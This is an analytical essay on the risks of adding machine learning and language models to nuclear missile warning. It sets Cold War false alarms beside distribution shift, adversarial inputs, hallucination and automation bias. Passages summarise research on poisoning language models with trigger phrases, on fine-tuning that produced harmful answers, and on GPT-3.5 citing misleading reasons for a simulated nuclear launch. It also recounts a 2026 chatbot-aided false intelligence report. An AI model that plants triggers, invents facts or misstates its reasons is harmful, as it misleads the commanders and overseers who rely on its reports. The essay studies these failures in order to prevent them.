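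Provenance checks would probably have stopped the alarm of 9 November, though nobody can be sure because investigators never found the exact failure. They would not necessarily have stopped the two in March 1980, when a radar site and a satellite ground station themselves sent out test data as real, because equipment with a valid key could have attached a valid code to the false data. For leaked exercises, provenance checks are a better remedy than learning, but officers would still need to compare the warning with other sensors' data.

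### The incidents compared

| Incident | Cause | Likely effect of a learned component | Simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar echo from the Moon | Little, because the radar was new and had few examples | Calculate the Moon's position and reject its echo |
| October 1979 | Radar misread a falling rocket body | Some help, given examples of similar objects | Check the track against a catalogue of objects in orbit |
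| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack on live displays | No benefit at the sensors; possible false confidence further along | Separate test computers, provenance checks and comparison with sensors |
| 5 and 6 March 1980 | Test data sent as real | Little | Label test data at the source and notify users |
| 15 March 1980 | Training launch with an uncertain path | Probably a quicker estimate of the path | Track for longer; advance notice of launches |
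| May and June 1980 | Faulty circuit changed missile counts | Probably an alert, but no way to rule out an attack without sensor data | Compare each outgoing count with the main computer's |
| September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Some help after several years of data | Second viewing angle; check for movement |
| January 1995 | Research rocket resembled a Trident | Little, because the rocket was unlike earlier ones from the site | Deliver the launch notice to the radar crew |

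Learning looks most useful for the training launch of March 1980. Every test launch produces a record of the missile's early flight and where it came down. A model trained on thousands of these records might recognise the type of missile and predict when its engine would stop, which would narrow the range of possible impact points. The model still could not establish why the crew had launched the missile.

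Engineers thought of many of the simpler remedies only after an alarm, so this comparison unfairly favors them. Those remedies also did not end the problem. GAO reported in 1985 that false events at NORAD had not stopped, although Marsh's figures show no Threat Assessment Conferences from 1981 to 1983. An anomaly detector does not require anyone to foresee the particular fault, so it is worth adding one alongside written checks. A detector that finds four faults in ten is useful if it sends a technician to inspect a circuit, but it could not replace the program that compares every outgoing count with the main computer's.

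## Failures that learned components add

A learned component can give a wrong answer when every circuit works and the training went as planned. Some of the causes are old problems in a new form, and the toy launch detector is enough to show how most of them work. It scores a bright spot by its brightness *I* and movement *m*, using

*z* = 0.08*I* + 1.5*m* − 7,

and reports a launch when *z* is above zero, which is the same as *p* above 0.5.

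### Unfamiliar data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. The toy detector gives the fainter missile, with a brightness of 30 and a movement of 3.2, a score of 0.2 and reports it. If the sensor ages and reads every brightness 20 per cent too low, the missile's brightness becomes 24, its score falls to −0.28 and the detector misses it, even though the software has not changed. A replacement sensor that read 20 per cent too high would cause a false alarm. A still patch of warm ground with a brightness of 80 would register as 96, and its score would rise from −0.6 to 0.68.

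Older software has the same weakness. A written threshold of 50 also goes out of date when the sensor changes, and the 1960 alarm came from a condition the designers had not allowed for. But an engineer who installs a new sensor can find that number and recalculate it. A network with millions of weights has no line that records how its output depends on the sensor, so engineers have to measure its performance on new data. Performance can drop a lot, as Pang and colleagues found when they tested infrared detectors on images from other datasets.

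The largest shift in the input data would be from peace to war. An attack might bring jamming, destroyed radars and nuclear explosions in the sensors' field of view, and engineers have no recordings of that combination.

A detector may also give no sign that an input is unlike its training data. Suppose the brightest event in the training data had a brightness of 100, and direct sunlight then produces a reading of 500 with no movement. The toy detector gives this reading a score of 33, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 200 trillion that it is not a launch.

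*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that a common type of neural network behaves similarly. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores follow a linear formula like the toy detector's. If an input keeps getting more extreme in one direction, it ends up in a single region, where in almost every case one score keeps growing relative to the others and confidence approaches 100 per cent. Real sensors have a maximum reading, so an actual input may never go far enough for the proof to apply. The paper also reports high confidence on ordinary images of kinds absent from training.

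A detector's confidence can be wrong on familiar inputs too. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 events that it scores at 0.9 are real launches. If engineers train a detector on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mixture, a score of 0.99 means the odds of a launch are 99 to 1. But if harmless events outnumber launches by 1,000 to 1 in service, the same score means odds of 99 to 1,000, or a probability of about 9 per cent. Engineers can correct the score if they know the real ratio. They can estimate it for missile launches by counting past events, but nobody knows it for nuclear attacks.

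Oko's computer showed similar misplaced confidence in 1983, when it gave a false warning its highest confidence level. Engineers can now add a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data, which would catch the reading of 500. But a mass attack would also be unlike the training data, so the monitor would have to pass flagged inputs to people and never discard them.

### Inputs crafted by an adversary

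A learned detector that works well on natural inputs can fail on inputs that someone has designed to mislead it. The reason is partly arithmetic. Take a detector that adds up all 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by only 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way:

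65,536 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 6.6

That is enough to raise the estimated probability of a launch from 1 per cent to about 88 per cent. If small changes of the same size were random, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03. Tests with random noise would therefore make the detector look very robust.

A rival country can influence what an American satellite sees, although it cannot alter single pixels in the images without breaking into the system. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) tried a physical attack in *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs*. They put small light bulbs on a board in a computed pattern and had people carry it in front of an infrared camera. The detector's average precision, a standard score that reflects both missed people and false detections, fell by about 34 per cent. A blank board of the same size lowered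 it by about 15 per cent, so much of the effect came from the pattern. Fooling a satellite this way would be much harder, because nobody fully controls the shape of a rocket plume.

An attacker can also tamper with the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on text that included planted documents. About 250 of these were enough to make every model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The largest model needed no more of them than the smallest, although it trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The attack was deliberately harmless, and a trigger that caused a convincing false report might be harder to plant.

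Rivals have always supplied some of the data for missile warning, because they choose which missiles to test and how. Decoys and jamming also predate machine learning. Learned detectors add a new weakness, because an attacker with a copy of the detector, or a similar enough one, can calculate a disguise that looks meaningless to a person. An attacker could also plant a trigger, an input pattern that makes the detector fail, and tests that did not include the trigger would not reveal it.

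### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two detectors can pass the same test for different reasons. Suppose every launch in a test set is bright and moving, and every harmless event is dim and still. One detector might learn to use only brightness *I*, with *z* = 0.2*I* − 10, while another learns to use only movement *m*, with *z* = 4*m* − 6.

| Event | *I* | *m* | Brightness detector | Movement detector |
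|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear launch, in the test set | 80 | 3 | *p* = 0.998 | *p* = 0.998 |
| Warm ground, in the test set | 20 | 0 | *p* = 0.002 | *p* = 0.002 |
| Sunlight on cloud, in service | 90 | 0 | *p* above 0.999 | *p* = 0.002 |
| Fainter missile, in service | 30 | 3.2 | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.999 |

Detectors that score about equally well on a test set can perform differently in conditions the test set lacks, so the test set cannot show which one to buy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that this happens even when one team trains the same design on the same data. They trained a model to detect eye disease in photographs several times, changing only the random numbers that the training started from. The resulting models did about equally well on the standard test, but their results diverged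 on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training.

Written programs can differ in this way too. Each of Knight and Leveson's 27 student programs passed its own set of 200 test cases, and most then failed on others. But differences between written programs come from people's decisions, and a reviewer can look for them in the code. D'Amour's team got different behaviour from models trained with identical code. A certificate for one trained model is therefore little evidence about another from the same training procedure.

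The same problem returns each time engineers retrain a model. Suppose they add more glints to the toy detector's training data, and the weight on brightness falls from 0.08 to 0.07. The score for sunlight on cloud drops from 0.2 to −0.7, which removes that false alarm. The fainter missile's score drops from 0.2 to −0.1, so the detector now misses a launch it used to catch. Overall accuracy can hide such losses. If accuracy on 3,000 events rises from 99.0 to 99.2 per cent, the new version makes six fewer mistakes, but it may have corrected 16 old ones and introduced 10 new ones.

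Retraining a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the new version gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original version did not. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

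A software update can break something that used to work. Engineers limit this risk by listing the lines they changed and testing everything that depends on them. Retraining can change every weight, so it leaves no such list. After retraining, engineers therefore have no sound basis for retesting only the part they meant to fix, although nobody has shown that an infrared detector would change as strangely as GPT-4o did.

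### False but fluent text

Language models sometimes produce false statements that read like true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang trace this to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns from a large collection of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. They argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because it cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's.

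The second cause is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". A test could instead deduct 9 points for each wrong answer. At 90 per cent confidence, the expected score for answering would then be 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for "I don't know", so answering would improve the expected score only above that level of confidence.

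A language model in a warning system could do serious damage by inventing a detail. Suppose a satellite reports a launch, the radars have not yet detected anything, and the model's summary for a commander says "radar confirmed". The commander would believe that two independent sensors agreed when only one had reported.

Older software is only a partial precedent for failures in language models. In June 1980 the multiplexer put false counts into correctly formatted messages, and the receiving computers accepted them. But the counts changed erratically, unlike those in a real attack, which helped officers reject them. A language model produces text that fits the patterns of real reports and can add consistent supporting details, so officers would lose that clue.

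### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military then made plans to intercept the ship, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other person, said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had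 prepared it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. They called the operation off. One source said the report "almost started a war" and was "entirely false".

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, gives the fullest account of what the analyst did. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent the report out.

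CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. Neither the Pentagon nor US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, immediately commented. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that the reporting does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials discovered the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but CNN's own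 text says that analyst wrote the report.

The failure was a false report that reached commanders, and the error was the misidentified cargo. The fault is unknown. The chatbot may have invented a fact or drawn a bad inference from a vague description of goods with several uses. The intelligence that the analyst entered may have been misleading. Or the first answer may have contained doubts that disappeared when AI reformatted it. Each of these faults would need a different remedy. Because we don't know which occurred, the case is weak evidence about why language models make errors, though it is good evidence that AI-assisted errors can reach armed forces.

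The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Military readers are used to trusting reports in the official format, just as Strategic Air Command's computers accepted any message in the format of an attack warning. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crises at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of the data behind it. To Keating, the episode looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

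None of this happened in a missile warning system. The officials who stopped the operation also had time to reopen the report, but an intercontinental missile would leave them 30 minutes at most.

### Success on one try and on every try

A conventional program normally gives the same answer for the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. A slight change to the question can also lead to a wrong answer.

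*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in 18 models from several companies. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their success rate averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. They did not lack the basic ability, since each of the five got at least one answer right in every group of questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

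Some of this drop comes from repetition alone. If each of four independent answers has a 97 per cent chance of being right, all four will be right only 88.5 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). Single-try accuracy is therefore a poor guide for a system that has to work continuously.

The team kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and also looked for failures that would strike people as absurd. Error rates on a random sample of easy questions should therefore be lower. But 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped far less than it did with text. This is especially concerning for general-purpose models used to interpret satellite images. It is weak evidence about specialised infrared detectors, most of which give the same score to the same image every time.

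Removing the randomness from a language model would make it more predictable but not more accurate, because it would repeat its mistakes as consistently as its correct answers.

### Looking for the fault

In June 1980 NORAD restored its computers to their earlier configuration and saw the false counts again. It traced them to a multiplexer and then, with some remaining doubt, to one chip. An investigation of a trained network could also begin by reproducing the failure.

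This first step can be easier than it was in 1980. An infrared detector's weights do not wear out, so engineers who have saved the weights, the input and the software settings should be able to replay a false alarm. Replaying a language model's output takes more care. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order of some additions and so how the computer rounded the results. After He's team rewrote those calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

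The next step is to find which part of the network produced the answer. This is easy for the toy detector, where sunlight on cloud scores 0.2 because brightness contributes 7.2, movement contributes nothing and the constant subtracts 7. In a large network, millions of weights or more may contribute, and few of them can be interpreted on their own.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a substitute network that imitates the model but whose parts, called features, more often correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced which features led to a given answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers found features that normally make the model decline to answer, and others, active for familiar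 names, that switch off this refusal. They suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch it off even though the model could not recall a suitable paper.

The researchers tested this account by intervening in the network. The model originally declined to answer when asked what sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, played. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it answered that he played chess.

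An investigator could not have learned how the model added 36 and 59 by asking it. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, but the model's explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

The method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network also leaves out part of what the original does, so an investigator could miss the cause of a failure, or find only one of several causes.

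Investigators can sometimes explain the effects of retraining too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the kind of training that Betley's team had used. One feature, which they linked to toxic characters in the training text, had become more active. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored normal answers. This comes close to a complete fault investigation, but the further training can have side effects of its own.

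Even a perfect trace of a failure might not lead to a faulty part. A chip has a data sheet, so an engineer can establish that it sent a 2 when it should have sent a 0. No document specifies what a particular weight or feature in a network should be. In the toy detector, investigators can explain the false alarm completely without finding a wrong number, because the weight on brightness that causes it also helps catch the fainter missile.

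The older investigations also had limits, but NORAD could still protect itself against the false counts of 1980 because its main computer held the correct numbers. When a detector has to decide whether a bright spot is a missile or sunlight, a program can't check the decision this way because the correct answer isn't stored elsewhere.

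## What people and organisations can be counted on to catch

In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, people recognised that a warning was false before anyone ordered an attack. Those who promise to keep a human "in the loop" assume that this person would also catch an AI's mistakes. To catch them, a person needs information that doesn't come from the machine, time to use it, authority to act on it and a reason to doubt the machine. Some of the officers on duty had far more of these than others.

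| What the person needs | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Satellite and radar data that showed no matching launches | The same, plus telephone calls to NORAD | Little: no radar confirmation, and satellite images that bad weather may have spoiled |
| Time | Doubts within a minute; formal rejection took up to eight | Doubts within two or three minutes | Less than the missiles' flight time, with radar confirmation possible only late in it |
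| Authority | NORAD's commander could reject the warning | NORAD could reject the warning, but Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled its own alert | Petrov could call the warning false but probably could not hold it back |
| Reason to doubt | The display did not match the sensors | Erratic counts that differed between posts | Only five missiles, reported by a new and unreliable system |

Petrov's case is the most famous but offers the weakest support for relying on human judgement. He had little evidence beyond the warning, and his best reason to doubt it was that it showed so few missiles. He would not have had that reason if the computer had reported 500. The American officers were in a much stronger position because they could look at data straight from the sensors.

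The run of successes is also short. If people accepted one serious false alarm in ten, they would still have had a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of rejecting all six that led to Threat Assessment Conferences from 1977 to 1983.

### Two verdicts on June 1980

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the total system worked in June 1980. The electronics produced false information, but people judged it correctly and prevented any irreversible reaction. Podvig, who later reviewed the declassified documents, is much more critical. The officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though their satellite and radar data showed no attack. He sees no reasonable explanation for the Threat Assessment Conference on 3 June, which began nine minutes after NORAD had called the information false. The alert lasted more than half an hour.

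On 6 June the officers knew that the system had recently produced false counts, but SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. SAC kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

The two verdicts rest on different tests. Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone did something that could not be undone. By that test, starting the bombers' engines was a minor precaution, and an officer who waited for certainty might have lost the bombers in a real attack. Podvig accepts that the step was reversible but asks whether people acted on what they knew, and on both days they were slow to do so. His test is more useful for AI because it shows that a person can correctly doubt a machine and still carry out the steps it has set off.

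Procedure caused much of the delay. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether any checklist could cover every situation, and Podvig notes that the officers' checklists had no entry for a display they did not trust. The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the alarm of 3 June, and worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the system to cause more confusion.

In 1980 SAC could resolve its doubts by telephoning NORAD. Podvig imagines the same call about an assessment generated by a sophisticated AI. The call might not resolve SAC's doubts if NORAD's staff did not know how the software had reached its conclusion.

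### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists study automation bias by giving people advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries this way. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change the answer.

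People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving the AI's advice. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge makes people most willing to defer. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because half of the advice was correct.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had also attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Judging by the counts, these are percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers'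 statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets had done much better in the practice rounds. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

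Even the cadets' rate of accepting false alarms, 8.3 per cent, would be too high if one officer were the only safeguard. NORAD had 2.7 serious false alarms a year in 1979 and early 1980. An officer who accepted 8.3 per cent of those would accept one about every four and a half years. Several officers would catch more of them, but only if they did not all rely on the same display.

The cadets also had an advantage over Petrov because, in the easier rounds, they could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this comparison because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could have verified the answer. A satellite report that no radar can yet confirm is more like those harder rounds.

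The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 44 per cent of trials for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians. These figures are probably far too high, because they count everyone who kept the same answer after correct advice, and seem to include people who were right from the start. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a danger when the machine gives no warning, which is how automation bias would contribute to a missed attack.

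In air defence, people have died both when crews trusted a system that was wrong and when they rejected one that was right. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, and the crews, whose established practice favoured the automated settings, did not stop them. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. Their paper, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, uses Army and Navy air defence as one of three case studies and warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into "obvious errors".

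In the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao tested 113 people in a situation closer to Petrov's. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

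| Group | Share that launched in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had clearly failed once in the first four | 9.1% |

The groups were small, and the percentages fit totals of only 3, 11 and 4 people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human expert, so people may have been deferring to confident advice of any kind. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Real commanders might be more careful with real weapons, but they would also be under far more stress and might have used the software for years without seeing it fail.

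The third group's result is encouraging because it suggests that operators could be trained cheaply by letting them see the AI make a serious mistake in an exercise. But the last crisis tested only how the group responded to a doubtful warning, so it cannot show whether the same lesson would make operators slower to believe a true one.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied how people used an AI's predictions in an online fact-checking task. People gave the predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also put less effort into checking when the AI's confidence was high. The best policy for that task was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and send the uncertain ones to people.

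Having people review only the outputs a system is unsure about is a sensible way to sort thousands of factual claims, where a few mistakes do little harm. In missile warning, however, the confident mistakes are the most dangerous. Under this policy, no one would have reviewed Oko's high-confidence false warning of 1983.

A good reputation can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that their adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training", and told others that it was still being tested. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response was reasonable, since a tested system deserves more trust, but in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. A certificate would be a similar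 description, and would make officers more willing to accept any errors the tests had missed.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. This could cancel part of the benefit of a better detector. If a detector raises two serious false alarms a year and officers accept 5 per cent of them, they accept one every ten years on average. If a better detector raises only one a year but officers accept 10 per cent, they still accept one every ten years.

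Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The explanation may also be false. Tao gave the same crises to GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. It launched in nine of ten runs when the AI adviser recommended it, and in none without an adviser. In five of those nine runs, it cited the warning indicators as its reason for launching and did not mention the adviser. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is also a reason not to assume that a second AI would catch the first one's mistakes.

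Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently. When the fused model described earlier classified sunlight on a cloud as an attack, a paragraph of reasons might have persuaded an officer that the classification was right. An officer who saw the two scores behind the result, 10 for infrared and 0 for radar, would know exactly what to check.

### What the pledges leave open

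In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called this a big victory for Biden after China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months. But according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the declaration was not a formal agreement, and neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. They negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that each already favoured.

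The wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that might lead to it. If an AI falsely reported an attack and a president ordered retaliation in response, a human would still have controlled the decision, and neither country would have broken its commitment.

Xi reached a broader understanding with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Using the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence, Bessent first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a decision to put bombers on alert, as SAC did in June 1980, but the second probably would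 not. The first also seems to accept that the AI makes the decision and a person takes some part in it.

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so no text can settle which version is right. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

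An "involved" human could be an officer who compares an alert with raw radar data, or one who presses a release button twice because of what the screen shows. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, raises this problem in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. It is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders need it to keep up.

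US Strategic Command already depends on AI for some of its work. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, quoted Strategic Command's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission and help to analyse large streams of data. It is unclear from the quotation whether this includes missile warning. In the same speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball warned that the speed AI makes possible could endanger human oversight.

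Speed could also help oversight, because a report that arrives a minute sooner gives an officer another minute to check it. But commanders might use that minute to act sooner, or cut the staff who would have done the checking. In conventional targeting, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an AI-based system, Maven, to match the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues rightly cite this as an example of AI's benefits, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

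Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The history of the false alarms suggests that such an agreement could specify, for example, a minimum time for human assessment and a source of sensor data that does not pass through the AI. The two countries would find it hard to verify these safeguards because they keep the details of their warning systems secret.

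### Accidents that organisations produce

An officer without automation bias can still act on a machine's wrong output because standing orders require it. Kahn and colleagues make this point about AI, and SAC's instruction to alert its crews on any indication of attack is an example. In such cases, better judgement by the person on duty is of limited use, and the organisation that writes the orders has to provide the safeguard.

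In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

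His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. They had plenty of authority and some time, but they relied on an instrument that didn't measure the valve's actual position.

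Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complex. NORAD's line check, which carried the false missile counts of June 1980, is a clear example.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He considered them a hard test of the theory because they had never caused an accidental nuclear war. He found many incidents that could have ended much worse. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They told NORAD that a missile was about to hit Florida. NORAD learned that the report was false only after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion.

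In another of his cases, SAC kept a B-52 bomber in the air near the Thule radar in Greenland as a safeguard. If contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, which would have looked to NORAD like the start of a Soviet attack.

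Sagan thought that organisations learn too little from such events. Commanders have reasons to hide mistakes or blame a junior operator, and secrecy keeps one unit's experience from reaching another. The New Jersey incident supports his view. A simulated attack passed for a real one there in 1962, and this happened again at NORAD in 1979 and twice in March 1980.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had reached more hopeful conclusions by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Crews train constantly, and several people monitor the same task. Even the most junior sailor on deck who sees a danger must stop flight operations without first asking a superior. La Porte later replied to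 Sagan that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. They had tried to explain why some organisations did so much better than theories like Perrow's predicted.

Like carrier crews, missile warning crews had a lot of practice. They handled thousands of routine conferences a year, which helped them recognise harmless events. But a carrier crew sees within seconds whether a landing has gone well, whereas a warning crew has never seen a real attack and so cannot learn from experience whether it has become too quick to dismiss alarms.

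NORAD's record from 1979 to 1985 partly supports both sides. The first corrections, such as the rule on test data and the software trap, did not prevent further alarms. Later repairs were more thorough, and from 1981 to 1983 no alarm led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

But false events were still occurring when GAO testified to Congress in 1985. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reports that equipment was becoming obsolete and that the central command post still lacked an uninterruptible power supply, which was due that November. Modern computers would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest. Congress had recommended quarterly reports on the modernisation, but GAO found no evidence that they were being submitted. NORAD had become better at containing false events than at preventing them. This was progress, but it relied on people and procedures continuing to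 catch errors from ageing machines.

GAO also found that NORAD's programmers had difficulty changing the software because it did not keep the system's functions separate. This is an example of what Perrow calls interactive complexity, and retraining a large neural network poses a similar problem.

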